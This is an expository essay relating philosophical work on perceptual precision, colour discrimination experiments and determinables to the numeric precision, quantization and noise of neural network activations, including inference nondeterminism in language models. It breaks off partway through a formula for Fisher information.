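# How precisely neural network activations represent magnitudes, and whether experiences based on them would be exact or blurred

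## What precision means for an experience and for a network state

In the philosophy of perception, an experience is more precise when it covers a narrower range of values. The philosopher Ned Block gives an example in *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision* (2015). One visual representation attributes to a person a height between 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet, and another attributes a height between 5 feet 8 inches and 5 feet 10 inches. The second is more precise because its range is two inches rather than six. Any magnitude, meaning any property that comes in degrees, can be represented more or less precisely in this sense, including length, brightness and loudness.

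Artificial neural networks also respond to magnitudes, using numbers that are inexact in ways engineers can measure. Noise can change these numbers while the magnitude stays the same, and digital hardware rounds them to a limited set of values, which engineers call quantization. (Engineers also use "precision" for the format in which a computer stores a number, which is different from the width of the range an experience covers.) Human experience, by contrast, often seems to present one exact shade or loudness. If a network had an experience of brightness, would it be exact, or would the noise and rounding blur it? We can ask this without deciding whether any network has experiences. But the question combines several kinds of inexactness, and human colour vision is a good case for distinguishing them.

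### Crimson at the centre, red at the edge

The fovea, the high-density centre of the retina, covers a part of the scene about twice as wide as a thumb at arm's length. A person who looks straight at a crimson object sees it as a specific shade. When the same object is at the edge of the visual field, the person sees it only as red, according to the philosopher Andrew Lee (2021) in *Modeling Mental Qualities*. This peripheral experience is compatible with any shade within a certain range. It may represent the object as having some specific shade, but it leaves open which one, so it does not replace crimson with another exact shade, such as brick. Lee finds the same contrast between seeing a thing nearby and far away, seeing with glasses and without them, and touching a texture with the fingertips and with the back.

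The example of peripheral colour shows what it would mean for one experience to be less precise than another. It only has to make sense to serve that purpose, even if peripheral colour in fact always has an exact shade that the observer fails to register. In *Solely Generic Phenomenology*, Block (2015) considers it plausible but "not compelling" that a person may see a distant thing as red without seeing any specific shade.

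When an observer shifts from a direct look at an object to a sideways one, the activity in their visual system changes. What that activity represents may also change, and so may what it is like to see the object. To explain the blur, we have to say which of these changes is responsible, so each needs its own name.

### Character, content, vehicle and activation

Phenomenal character is what it is like to have an experience. For example, seeing crimson differs in phenomenal character from seeing mere red. Lee describes phenomenal character partly in terms of mental qualities, such as those involved in seeing red, feeling pain or smelling cinnamon. Mental qualities belong to the experience, whereas perceptible qualities, such as the redness of a tomato, belong to the object perceived.

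Content is how a state represents things to be. Block takes a percept's content to be the condition under which the percept is accurate. He holds that a simple percept picks out an individual item and attributes a property to it, and is accurate only if the item has that property. A percept's content is less precise when more cases would make the percept accurate. For example, a percept that attributes a height between 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 10 is accurate of someone who is 5 feet 9 but not of someone who is 5 feet 11, while one that attributes a height between 5 feet 6 and 6 feet is accurate of both.

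The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow the distinction between vehicle and content from the philosophy of mind to clear up a confusion in neural network research, where "feature" sometimes means a component inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. A vehicle and its content can differ in precision. For example, the word "reddish" has an imprecise meaning even when it is printed in sharp type.

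In a network, the vehicles are patterns of activations. An activation is the number that a unit of the network takes for a given input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit whose activation is large whenever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero otherwise. If changing that activation also shifts the network's output towards or away from blue things, there is good reason to associate the unit with blue. Most units are less specific. Single units often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for directions across many units. A layer's activations form a list of numbers h, and a list of weights w of the same length defines a direction. The activation along that direction is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. This sum is also a single number for each input, and it can rise and fall with a magnitude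 such as brightness.

An activation does not necessarily represent anything. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several fields use the notion of representation, uses "internal state" as a neutral term for measured states, including the activations of hidden units, whether or not they represent anything. Williams and colleagues reserve "representation" for internal components whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Suppose the activation along one direction in a network is 0.62 when the network receives an image of a grey patch. That number is an exact property of the activation, but it does not determine whether the network represents one exact brightness, a range of brightnesses, or no brightness at all.

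### Two forms of representationalism

Representationalism is the view that what an experience represents determines its phenomenal character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) gives the example of Ludwig, who sees a real tomato in good light, and George Edward, who hallucinates one just like it. Both visually represent a red, tomato-shaped thing, and for the representationalist the redness in each experience is the redness of the represented tomato. On this view, explaining what George Edward's experience is like doesn't require a red item inside his head, even though his tomato does not exist.

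Representation alone is not enough for experience. The French word "rouge" written on a blackboard represents red, but the blackboard does not see red. The usual versions of the view therefore add that the representation must be of the right kind, for instance sensory, or ready to play a certain role in the system. A network that represents brightness would have to meet a further condition of this kind to count as experiencing anything under the theory.

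Philosophers describe the relation between an experience's content and its character in more than one way, and the choice matters a great deal for questions about precision. The weaker claim is that character supervenes on content, which means that two experiences with the same content have the same character. The stronger claim is that content grounds character, which means that an experience has its character because of its content. Some representationalists instead identify character with content, but Block objects that identity is symmetric, whereas content is meant to be the source of character.

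An example in *Phenomenal Precision and Some Possible Pitfalls* (2015), the philosopher Sascha Fink's commentary on Block, shows how little supervenience requires. In the example, a gap appears to grow. Supervenience requires only that something in the experience's content changes, so it would hold even if the experience came to represent a smaller gap, a gap of another colour, or a twitch in the observer's toe. Grounding requires a change in content that accounts for the change in appearance, and it seems that only the representation of a growing gap would do that.

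When an observer turns to face an object, the experience may sharpen from red to crimson. If experience only supervenes on content, the content must also change, but it need not become more precise and could even become less so. If experience is grounded in content, the content must become more precise by a commensurate amount. Only grounding therefore allows an inference from the precision of a content to the precision of an experience. If researchers established that a certain network state represents a band of brightnesses, a representationalist who accepted grounding could predict an experience with a matching band. Someone who accepted only supervenience could predict that any two states with that content would be alike in character, but not how sharp either would be. Block thinks representationalists have meant grounding all along, and he argues against it that precision in experience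 and precision in content can differ.

Grounding still allows the vehicle to vary. Block points out that different internal states can support the same experience of a precise shade of red, so long as they all represent that shade. On this view, two networks that store their activations in different number formats could have equally precise experiences, provided that their contents agreed.

### Determinables and determinates

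Red is a determinable, and crimson is one of its determinates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* defines a determinate as a more specific way of having a more general property, the determinable. The terms are relative, so red is itself a determinate of colour. The logician W. E. Johnson introduced this use of the words in 1921.

Property P is a determinate of Q only if anything with P must also have Q, while something could have Q and lack P, as a red thing could be a shade other than scarlet. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Being red and square meets it relative to being red, but isn't a determinate of red, because a determinate is not a general property with an unrelated property added. Determinates at the same level also exclude each other, so nothing can be uniformly red and blue at once. A determinable can have several dimensions.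 A complete specification of a colour includes its hue, brightness and saturation, so a representation could in principle be exact about one of these and loose about another.

Johnson assumed that things are absolutely determinate, even where people can describe them only loosely. If so, the tomato has an exact shade whether or not anyone sees it, but an experience at the edge of vision can still represent it only as red, the determinable.

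### Four kinds of inexactness

Lee argues that precision and determinability vary independently, so an imprecise experience is not simply one with a determinable character. Take the colour experience a person has at the edge of vision at this moment, and the property of being exactly like it in colour. There is only one way to have this property, so it is maximally determinate, but it is also imprecise, because the experience represents no specific shade. Now suppose a person looks straight at a series of colour chips in good light and has an exact colour experience of each. The property of being one or another of those experiences is determinable, because there are many ways to have it, yet every one of its determinates is precise.

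An experience could cover a broad band of reds while there was a complete and definite fact about what it was like. Similarly, "between 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 10" is a completely specified range, although it leaves a person's exact height open. "Phenomenal red" can mean either a family of exact qualities or one coarse quality. Lee removes the ambiguity by modelling a quality as a region in a space of qualities, where the standard models use a point. Some philosophers may prefer to say that a coarse experience has a determinable quality and none of its determinates. Lee replies that even they need both notions to distinguish their view from the claim that the experience has one of many exact red qualities.

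A network's activations have definite values at any moment. Given this distinction, that doesn't show that any experience based on them would be of an exact shade. It shows at most that there would be a definite fact about what the experience was like, and that fact could be that the experience was coarse.

Lee uses two imaginary observers to distinguish noise, which is variation between occasions, from imprecision. Achilles has precise but noisy colour experiences, because his colour system produces exact experiences at random from a set. When he looks at the same scarlet chip ten times, he has a scarlet experience, then a crimson one, then a vermilion one, and so on. Zagreus has no foveal vision but an extremely reliable colour system, so his experiences are imprecise but free of noise. Ten looks at the chip give him ten identical experiences, each as coarse as an ordinary person's view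 of the chip from the corner of the eye.

Statisticians use "precision" differently, for the reciprocal of the variance, 1/σ², which goes up as noise goes down. Achilles is the imprecise one in that sense. Lee illustrates the two senses with a round of bullets fired at a target, where statistical precision is how closely the holes cluster and the precision of an experience is how small each hole is.

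A network can resemble either Achilles or Zagreus. If a direction takes the values 0.58, 0.62 and 0.65 on three presentations of the same brightness, it is noisy, like Achilles. If the hardware rounds every activation to the nearest tenth, and the direction takes the value 0.6 each time for a band of neighbouring brightnesses, it is repeatable, like Zagreus. The likeness is only partial, because these are facts about activations, while Achilles and Zagreus differ in their experiences.

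Noise might still cause imprecision in experience. If a visual system's signals are too noisy to distinguish scarlet from vermilion or crimson, the system might produce a less specific experience of red. Noise would then show up in experience as imprecision. Lee treats this as an empirical hypothesis and doesn't take a side. It could be true of human beings but not of a given network, or the other way round.

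A description is vague when its borders are unclear. The range from 5 feet 8 to 5 feet 10 is imprecise because it spans two inches, but it isn't vague, because its ends are sharp. "Almost exactly 5 feet 9" covers a much narrower range but is vague, because that range has no definite cutoff. Block credits the philosopher Timothy Williamson with the observation that fuzzy borders are a matter of vagueness, not imprecision. Lee adds that vagueness usually belongs to words and concepts, and that a term that isn't vague can refer to an imprecise quality.

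### From stimulus to experience

Three links would connect a brightness in the world to a network's experience of brightness, and precision could change at each. Researchers can measure the precision of the link from stimulus to activation by testing how finely the activations distinguish one brightness from another, given the noise and rounding.

To work out what an activation represents, we need to know what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Williams and colleagues call this the search for a theory of content, and ask whether a direction in a network gets its content from its relation to inputs or to behaviour. Philosophers also disagree about how much of a state's content is determined inside the system. According to narrow representationalism, which *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) adopts for conscious brain states, the internal state alone fixes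 the content that determines experience. According to the wide view, the surroundings also contribute, so two identical networks in different environments could represent different things.

Theories of perception disagree about how the content of an experience relates to its character. Lee suggests that a representationalist would naturally equate the precision of an experience with the specificity of its content. A naive realist, who holds that perception puts people in direct contact with the properties of things, would say that a sharper experience is contact with a more determinate property. A qualia theorist, who takes character to be a feature of experience in its own right, could treat precision as something like the resolution of an image. On the qualia theorist's view, a complete account of what a network's activations represent would not settle how sharp its experience is.

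## Whether experiences present exact shades and intensities

A person who looks at a painted wall in good light seems to see one particular shade. The usual argument that this impression is correct starts from colour discrimination. People with normal vision notice very small differences between coloured surfaces placed side by side, and by most estimates they can tell apart well over a million surface colours this way. This suggests that each of these colours produces an experience with its own quality, because noticing that two surfaces differ seems to require first having an experience of each and then registering that the two experiences differ.

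In *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, Papineau (2015) argues against what he calls the orthodox view, that people can see a million colours. Other philosophers have used this view to argue that perception represents more than people have concepts for, because nobody seems to have a million colour concepts. If human colour experience is much coarser than it seems, a coarse experience in a network would be less strange.

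### Measuring the smallest visible difference

A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference between two stimuli that an observer detects at a set rate of success. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, measured these differences for colour in eight participants. On each trial, a participant saw three blob-shaped objects, two with the same surface colour and one with a different colour, and picked the odd one out. All the colours had equal luminance, so the task tested hue and saturation rather than brightness. The researchers set the threshold at the colour difference at which participants chose correctly on 66.7% of trials, halfway between the one-third success rate expected from guessing and a perfect score.

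A complete map of these thresholds would normally take far too many trials, because the reference colour and the comparison colour can each vary in two dimensions. Hong and colleagues needed only about 6,000 trials per participant, because a program chose the most informative pairs of colours and they assumed that thresholds change smoothly from one colour to the next. They then checked the map against another 6,000 trials per participant. The correlation between predicted and directly measured thresholds averaged 0.84 across participants.

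Thresholds were smallest near the background grey and increased for colours further from grey. The just noticeable difference therefore varies across colour space. It also depends on the task, the size and duration of the stimulus, and the light the observer's eyes have adapted to.

Hong and colleagues calculated thresholds from the trials using a model in which each look at a colour produces a random value from a bell-shaped distribution centred on that colour. The model observer treats the two closest values as the matching pair and picks the remaining object. A threshold in this model reflects how much the internal signal changes relative to the noise. The researchers point out that they cannot determine from their data whether a large threshold comes from more noise or from a signal that changes more slowly. The model also includes no assumption about what the colours look like. Lee's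 imaginary observer Achilles, whose colour experiences are exact but vary at random, would also have measurable thresholds, and we could not infer from them that each of his experiences was exact.

Researchers estimate how many colours people can tell apart by calculating how many threshold-sized steps fit into the range of colours that surfaces can have. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, gives a total of 2,279,381 from a calculation that Pointer and Attridge published in 1998. The total is less certain than its seven digits suggest. In *The Number of Discernible Object Colors is Unknown*, Masaoka, Berns and colleagues (2012) repeated the estimate for many kinds of lighting and with several models of colour appearance, and concluded that the models' limitations make them unreliable for this purpose. Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner (2020) report in *Colors and Things*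 that published figures range from a dozen to ten million, partly because people who ask how many colours there are mean different things. The orthodox argument only requires the total to be very large.

### Telling shades apart and recognising them

People are much worse at comparing colours when they see them one after another. Citing a 1955 study by Hamwi and Landis, Papineau says that even in ideal conditions, most observers can reliably judge only a few dozen surfaces to be the same or different when they see them at separate times. Colour vocabulary is smaller still. Briscoe, in *Colour Categorization and Categorical Perception*, contrasts the roughly 2 million shades that people can discriminate with the 11 basic colour terms of English.

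Hearing has a similar gap. People with absolute pitch can identify a note without a comparison note. Block reports that they can identify perhaps 100 pitches and discriminate many thousands, but are no better at discriminating pitches than other musically literate people. To listeners, each of those thousands of pitches seems to have its own distinct sound. Block suggests that this impression may come more from what it is like to hear a difference than from what it is like to hear each pitch.

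This suggestion requires that people can sometimes detect a difference between two things without experiencing them differently. Block gives examples of this. When two guitar strings differ slightly in pitch, their sound waves interfere and produce beats, an alternation of loud and soft. Strings at 440 and 441 hertz produce one beat per second. A listener who would hear the same pitch from each string alone can tell from the beats that the strings differ. Similarly, two colours that look different where they share a border can become indistinguishable when moved slightly apart. In both examples, the observer detects the difference without comparing two separate experiences.

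### A hundred colours and a difference detector

Papineau proposes that all fine colour discrimination works this way. On his account, two processes jointly produce colour experience. One, which he calls the surface classifier, assigns each surface to one of a limited number of colour categories. He uses 100 as an illustrative number and expects the real one to differ between people, with painters and interior decorators perhaps having many hundreds. He compares the classifier to a neural network with about a hundred output nodes, one of which becomes active for any given surface.

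The other process is a difference detector. It compares the light from neighbouring regions by subtracting one quantity from another, and keeps only whether the result is positive, negative or zero. It may do this along several dimensions, so that a person sees that the left surface is redder or brighter than the right. Both processes start from fine-grained information about wavelengths, but the classifier passes on only a category and the detector only a comparison.

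On this account, one pair of colour samples can look exactly like another even though all four samples have different colours. Suppose a series of orange samples is numbered so that each is just noticeably different from the next when the two are side by side. When a person looks at orange 23 beside orange 24, the classifier assigns both to the category orange, and the detector registers, say, that the left one is redder. Both processes give the same outputs for orange 27 beside orange 28, so the two pairs can look the same. On the orthodox view this is impossible, because each sample contributes its own look. Papineau accepts this surprising consequence. He says that a friend who described two hidden samples as both orange, with the left one redder, less yellow, less saturated and brighter, would have given you all the information you could get by looking.

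His account fits what colour vision is for. People use colour to recognise things such as ripe cherries, and a million categories would make this harder because ripe cherries vary in shade. They also use colour to find the edges of objects, and even the smallest difference between neighbouring regions helps with this. Koenderink and colleagues similarly distinguish colour differences, which help people divide up a scene, from colour qualities, which help them recognise objects. From data on daylight and how natural objects reflect it, they calculate that colour vision offers about a thousand useful signs for distinguishing things. That is ten times Papineau's illustrative number, but it counts only useful signs, and a person might have more colour experiences than are useful.

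Brain injuries provide some evidence that the two processes are separate. People with cerebral achromatopsia report that everything looks black, white and grey, yet they can easily find a boundary between surfaces that differ only in the wavelengths they reflect. Papineau infers that they have kept the difference detector but lost the surface classifier. Other patients can no longer see form but still experience hues, which suggests the opposite loss. These cases don't show that the classifier has few categories, because an injury could equally well destroy or spare a classifier with a million categories.

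Many people will object that they can see that the wall has an exact shade. Papineau replies that introspection shows that each small region of the visual field has definite properties, but not how it comes to have them. He thinks vision would seem just as it does now if the visual system delivered differences between regions directly, without first producing an exact experience of each one.

Even if Papineau is right that there are few colour responses, they would not necessarily be blurred. A screen that can display only a hundred colours still displays each of them exactly. If a hundred categories covered a million distinguishable surface colours, each category would cover ten thousand on average. A representationalist who thinks that an experience's content grounds its phenomenal character could conclude that an experience representing a surface only as orange is as broad as that category.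 But Papineau identifies phenomenal character with features of the representational vehicle, so on his view a response could have a sharp quality while standing for thousands of shades.

### Whether memory explains the gap

Defenders of the orthodox view can explain the poor results with successive colours by saying that observers experience the first colour exactly but cannot remember it precisely by the time they see the second. Memory loss could easily explain the results of the study by Hamwi and Landis, in which observers saw ten colour chips and tried to pick them out from much larger sets after delays of at least 15 minutes.

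Later work on memory also seems to support the orthodox view. Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Some Colors Appear More Memorable Than Others*, propose that a remembered colour combines a category, such as blue, with an estimate of the particular shade. The main result, according to PsyPost's *Study finds why some colors appear more memorable than others* (2015), is that people's memories shift towards the best examples of basic colours. In Neuroscience News' *Why It’s Hard To Remember Colors*, Jonathan Flombaum, one of the researchers, says that the brain perceives colour very precisely and that a label such as "blue" then affects what people think they saw. But the same shift appeared when participants matched colours without a delay, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The brain might also use the precise estimate without the person experiencing it.

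Papineau can accept that memory plays a part. He claims only that people have far fewer than a million responses to single surfaces, and allows that they may have many more than the few dozen they can match across time. He also discusses evidence that people remember colours better when they have names for them. Names might help people store an exact shade, or they might shape which responses people can have.

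A better test would show two colours at the same moment in different places, which removes both the delay and the shared border. Danilova and Mollon did this in *The comparison of spatially separated colours* (2006), showing pairs of coloured patches for 100 milliseconds at separations of up to 10 degrees of visual angle. Their *Cerebral Iconics* (2018) reports that thresholds for hue vary little whether the stimuli are close together or 10 degrees apart. In the 2006 experiment, thresholds were highest when the edges of the patches touched.

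These results are hard to explain with only a hundred categories and a detector for neighbouring regions. The detector would not work across a wide gap, so observers would have to rely on categories, and two shades in the same category would look alike. Papineau cites contrary evidence, a report that discrimination gets rapidly worse as surfaces move apart. He could also extend the detector to distant regions, but his argument that it exists to find edges would then no longer explain why it is so fine-grained. Brightness may fit his account better than hue, since luminance thresholds do increase with distance, as Danilova and Mollon note.

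The effect of delay needs a similar test. An experimenter could briefly show one colour, then a second elsewhere on the screen a fraction of a second later, and gradually lengthen the interval. If observers did almost as well as with simultaneous colours at first and then got worse, that would support the orthodox explanation. If they did badly even at the shortest intervals, that would support the explanation in terms of a limited stock of responses. The second colour has to appear in a new place because, as Papineau notes, some cells probably respond to changes of colour over time, and these could act as a difference detector for colours that follow each other immediately.

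Good colour discrimination across gaps of space and time would show that the brain has fine-grained information about each colour separately, but not that each fine-grained state is conscious. Papineau says that the number of conscious colour responses depends on how the brain is organised, and that neither discrimination tests nor introspection can easily reveal it. The evidence from separated patches makes it unlikely that the brain reduces hue to a hundred categories before comparing colours, but discrimination alone does not establish that people have a million exact colour experiences.

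### The speckled hen

Even if people have a million different colour experiences, each could be imprecise. Block illustrates this with contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern. One percept could represent a contrast as between 4% and 98%, and another as between 4.1% and 98.1%. The two percepts differ, but both are extremely imprecise. A more general question is whether an experience can present a determinable, such as red, without presenting any determinate of it, such as crimson.

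Philosophers discussed a version of this question in the 1940s using the example of a speckled hen. A person who glances at a hen with 48 speckles sees that it has many, but doesn't see it as having 48 rather than 47. Gilbert Ryle had put the problem to A. J. Ayer, who believed that perception makes people directly aware of sense-data, items that have exactly the features they appear to have. Ayer concluded that the sense-datum has many speckles but no definite number of them. Roderick Chisholm made the example well known in a 1942 paper, which treated it as a problem for the idea that people cannot be mistaken about what their senses directly give them.

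The problem is less serious for a representationalist. An actual object with many speckles must have a particular number of them, but a representation can leave the number out, as the sentence "the hen has many speckles" does. The content of an experience could therefore include a determinable without a determinate. The hen may not be an example of this, however, because the person may have an exact experience of every speckle and not have counted them. This explanation applies less readily to colour, because a shade is not made up of parts that a person could see and fail to count.

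### The intuition that everything looks some exact way

David Hume believed that experience is always exact. He held that every impression has a definite degree of each of its quantities and qualities, and that an impression seems confused only because it is faint and unsteady. His reasoning resembles the argument about sense-data. If an impression is itself coloured, it must have some exact colour, just as any coloured object must.

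Someone can have the intuition that experiences present exact shades without believing in impressions. Kelly (2001), in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience*, discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of two people looking at a scarlet scarf. One has the concept of scarlet, while the other has only the concept of red. Peacocke finds it obvious that there is a single shade that both experience in the same way. Kelly points out that Peacocke doesn't defend this intuition, and that someone could reasonably suppose that a painter, who knows many shades, sees the scarf differently from other people. Kelly thinks this alternative fails for other reasons, but it shows that Peacocke's intuition needs an argument.

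In 2010, Block objected to the idea that an experience could present a contrast as 22%, plus or minus 6%. He argued that there is no single look that something has when its contrast lies anywhere in that range, just as looking rectangular or triangular or circular is not one way for a thing to look. The just noticeable difference for stimuli of this kind was about 2%, so people could easily see differences between contrasts within the range. Block has since clarified that he doesn't think discrimination places an upper limit on how imprecise an experience can be.

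### Presence without an exact value

Stazicker (2018) argues in *The Visual Presence of Determinable Properties* that vision presents determinables without their exact determinates. He counts a property as visually present to a person if something seems to the person to have it and any faithful description of what the experience is like must mention it. He rejects an assumption he calls Determinacy, that whenever a determinable is visually present in good viewing conditions, a determinate of it is too.

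Stazicker's main argument relies on the limited resolution of vision. Suppose a person looks at a line that is exactly 10 centimetres long, from a distance at which vision cannot register differences smaller than about a hundredth of a centimetre. The visual system responds in the same way to any length between about 9.995 and 10.005 centimetres, so its response is not sensitive to the line's exact length. The response is sensitive to the line's being within that range, because in normal conditions it would not have occurred if the line had been outside it. Stazicker thinks we should expect experience to be accurate in normal conditions, and that this gives us reason to say that it presents the properties to which visual responses are sensitive. On this view, the person's experience presents a determinable length (between about 9.995 and 10.005 centimetres) rather than an exact one.

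The person doesn't have to experience the ends of the range or think in centimetres. Those are only ways someone else might describe the length that is present. The ends are also not sharp, because the probability of the response falls gradually as the length changes. To assign exact ends, we would have to decide exactly which conditions count as normal.

Someone could accept these facts about resolution and still hold that the experience presents exactly 10 centimetres. The experience would be accurate if the line was close enough to that length, just as people often accept "France is hexagonal" as true. Stazicker admits that this position is consistent but finds no reason to adopt it. The word "hexagonal" also has a strict use in geometry, which is a reason to think it refers to the exact shape even when people use it loosely. By contrast, nothing in visual experience, or in its effects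 on belief and behaviour, is sensitive to an exact length. The dispute is therefore about whether a state can represent a value more exact than anything it responds to or helps to cause.

Stazicker also answers Block's comparison with a list of separate shapes (rectangular, triangular and circular) by arguing that a determinable has a unity that such a list lacks. The lengths between 9.995 and 10.005 centimetres form one continuous band, and we can describe an experience of a length in that band without listing the exact lengths inside it. This reply removes the analogy with a list, but it works better for narrow bands than for wide ones. A band of lengths that nobody can tell apart could easily correspond to one look, while a band of contrasts from 16% to 28% includes many contrasts that people can tell apart.

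Introspection might still favour exactness. The philosopher Timothy Williamson says that a black circle on white paper looks perfectly circular to him, not almost circular, although he could not know by looking that it was perfect. Stazicker says this could mean two things. The first is that the circle looks the way a perfect circle looks, as a drooping tree can look the way a sad person looks. That is true of any shape that people cannot distinguish from a perfect circle, and it doesn't require the experience to present perfect circularity. The second is that the experience does present perfect circularity, but Stazicker doubts that introspection could tell Williamson so. Stazicker uses series of nearly identical shapes to argue that people cannot always detect differences between the properties their experiences present.

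His case is strongest for size and shape, and he regards colour as more difficult. Some philosophers think a surface's colour is its disposition to cause a certain experience in normal observers under normal conditions. On this view, vision can't be insensitive to exact colours, because surfaces that cause the same experience in those observers under those conditions have the same colour. Other philosophers identify a surface's colour with the way it reflects light. Vision is insensitive to exact ways of reflecting light, so this view is more compatible with experiences of determinable colours. But many different mixtures of wavelengths look the same to people, and some of the differences between them involve no change in hue, saturation or brightness. A defender of the second view has to decide whether these count as differences of colour before saying what an exact colour is.

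The same choice arises for intensities such as loudness. If loudness is a physical property of sound, a listener's limited sensitivity to it is a reason to think the experience presents a range of loudnesses. If loudness is instead a disposition to cause certain experiences in normal listeners, limited sensitivity to the physical sound does not show that the experience is inexact about loudness.

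## How finely a noisy, rounded activation can carry a magnitude

Researchers can read a network's activations and calculate how finely they distinguish one brightness from another, whereas they have to infer the limits of human colour discrimination from behaviour. This precision depends on how many distinct values the hardware can store for each activation, and on how much the activation varies while the brightness stays the same.

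### Why activations come in steps

A digital computer stores an activation in a fixed number of bits, although descriptions of neural networks usually treat it as a continuous quantity. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible patterns, so a 16-bit activation can take at most 65,536 values.

Bfloat16 is a common 16-bit number format in machine learning. It uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and seven for the fraction. An implied leading 1 before the fraction brings the total to eight significant bits. Between 1 and 2, the seven fraction bits give 128 equal steps, so neighbouring values are 1/128, or about 0.008, apart. The steps are half as large between 0.5 and 1 and twice as large between 2 and 4. This gives between two and three significant decimal digits at every scale.

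Another 16-bit format, FP16, has ten fraction bits and covers a smaller range. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23 fraction bits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which both 16-bit formats store as exactly 1 and FP32 stores as about 1.00012004.

Integer formats have far fewer values, 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. To use them, engineers divide the range of a group of numbers into equal steps. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the usual rule for b bits:

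step = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

stored integer = (x − min) / step, rounded to the nearest whole number

For numbers between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008 with 8 bits and 0.13 with 4 bits. The rule works badly when one number is much larger than the rest, and Kurtić and colleagues note that some activations are up to 100 times larger than the average. Adding a single value of 100 to a group of numbers between −1 and 1 increases the 8-bit step to about 0.4, which leaves only six stored values for everything between −1 and 1. Some newer formats limit this loss of precision by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests formats with 32 numbers per block.

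A network with 4-bit activations can still distinguish more than 16 brightnesses, because brightness can affect many activations at once. One activation could represent which sixteenth of the range a brightness falls in, and another could represent its position within that sixteenth. Together they could distinguish 256 brightnesses. Whether a network does anything like this depends on how it learns to encode brightness.

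### Where a fixed calculation gets its noise

A network's weights stay fixed after training, so a computer that performs the same operations on the same input in the same order gets the same activations every time. But noise can still arise in several ways.

Some of the imprecision is already in the network's input. Light reaches a camera as individual photons, and their number varies randomly. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average, the count typically varies by about 100, or 1%, between photographs of the same scene. Most digital image formats then round each pixel to one of 256 values per colour channel.

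Other variation comes from features of the input that have nothing to do with the magnitude. Two photographs may show equally bright patches with different textures, and an activation that mostly tracks brightness may also respond a little to texture. Features can also interfere with each other when a layer represents more features than it has units, because their directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose the directions for brightness and redness overlap, so that a tenth of the redness activation is mixed into the brightness activation. If the redness activation rises from 0 to 0.5, the brightness activation rises by 0.05 even though the brightness hasn't changed.

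Texture and interference produce the same error each time the network processes the same image, so the error isn't random. They act as noise only for a process that uses the brightness activation by itself. A later layer with access to the redness activation could subtract a tenth of it from the brightness activation and remove the interference. How noisy an activation is therefore depends partly on what other information the rest of the network can combine with it.

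The same sum can also vary from one run to the next, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives a sum that rounds to 1, and the result rounds to 1 again after adding 0.0027. The two totals differ by a full step of 1/128.

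*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes changes in the order of addition in language models to batch size, rather than to parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its programs divide up long sums differently depending on the batch's size, which varies with how many people are using the server at that moment. An identical batch would give identical results, but a user who sends the same request twice can't control the rest of the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation, and adds that the small differences spread through the network's layers and into the words it produces later.

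Thinking Machines used the same prompt 1,000 times to have a large language model describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The model always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the answers should have been identical, but it gave 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the fixed order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

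Slight noise in the activations can be enough to produce eighty different answers. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the numerical differences are usually only a few units in the last place, meaning a few of the smallest steps the format allows. They matter when two candidate words are almost equally probable, because they can reverse the words' order, and the chosen word affects all the words after it. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. One model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics test had a standard deviation across the 12 combinations of about 9 percentage points with bfloat16 and zero with FP32.

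A network that processes an image once, without generating text, has no chain of word choices to amplify such differences. For a bfloat16 activation between 0.5 and 1, three steps would be about 0.012, which is similar to the 1% camera noise above. In FP32, three steps would be less than a millionth. If the network always added numbers in the same order, processing the same image file repeatedly would produce identical activations, as free of noise as the experiences of Lee's Zagreus.

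### Measuring how much gets through

Let s be a magnitude such as brightness and f(s) the average activation it produces. The slope f′(s) is the rate at which the average activation changes as s changes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which is the typical distance between an activation and its average. Two magnitudes that differ by a small amount Δs produce average activations that differ by about f′(s)Δs. Dividing this difference by the noise gives the discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

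d′ = |f′(s)| Δs / σ

Suppose an ideal observer receives one activation from each of two patches and judges the patch with the higher activation to be brighter. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the observer is right 76% of the time when d′ is 1 and 92% of the time when d′ is 2. Only the ratio of slope to noise matters, which is why Hong and colleagues could not separate the two in their colour thresholds. Multiplying an activation by ten therefore doesn't make it more informative, because the noise also grows tenfold. Amplification reduces only the effect of noise or rounding that comes afterwards.

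Fisher information measures how much an activation reveals about the exact value of s. For Gaussian noise with the same σ at every magnitude, it is

I(s) = f′(s)² / σ²

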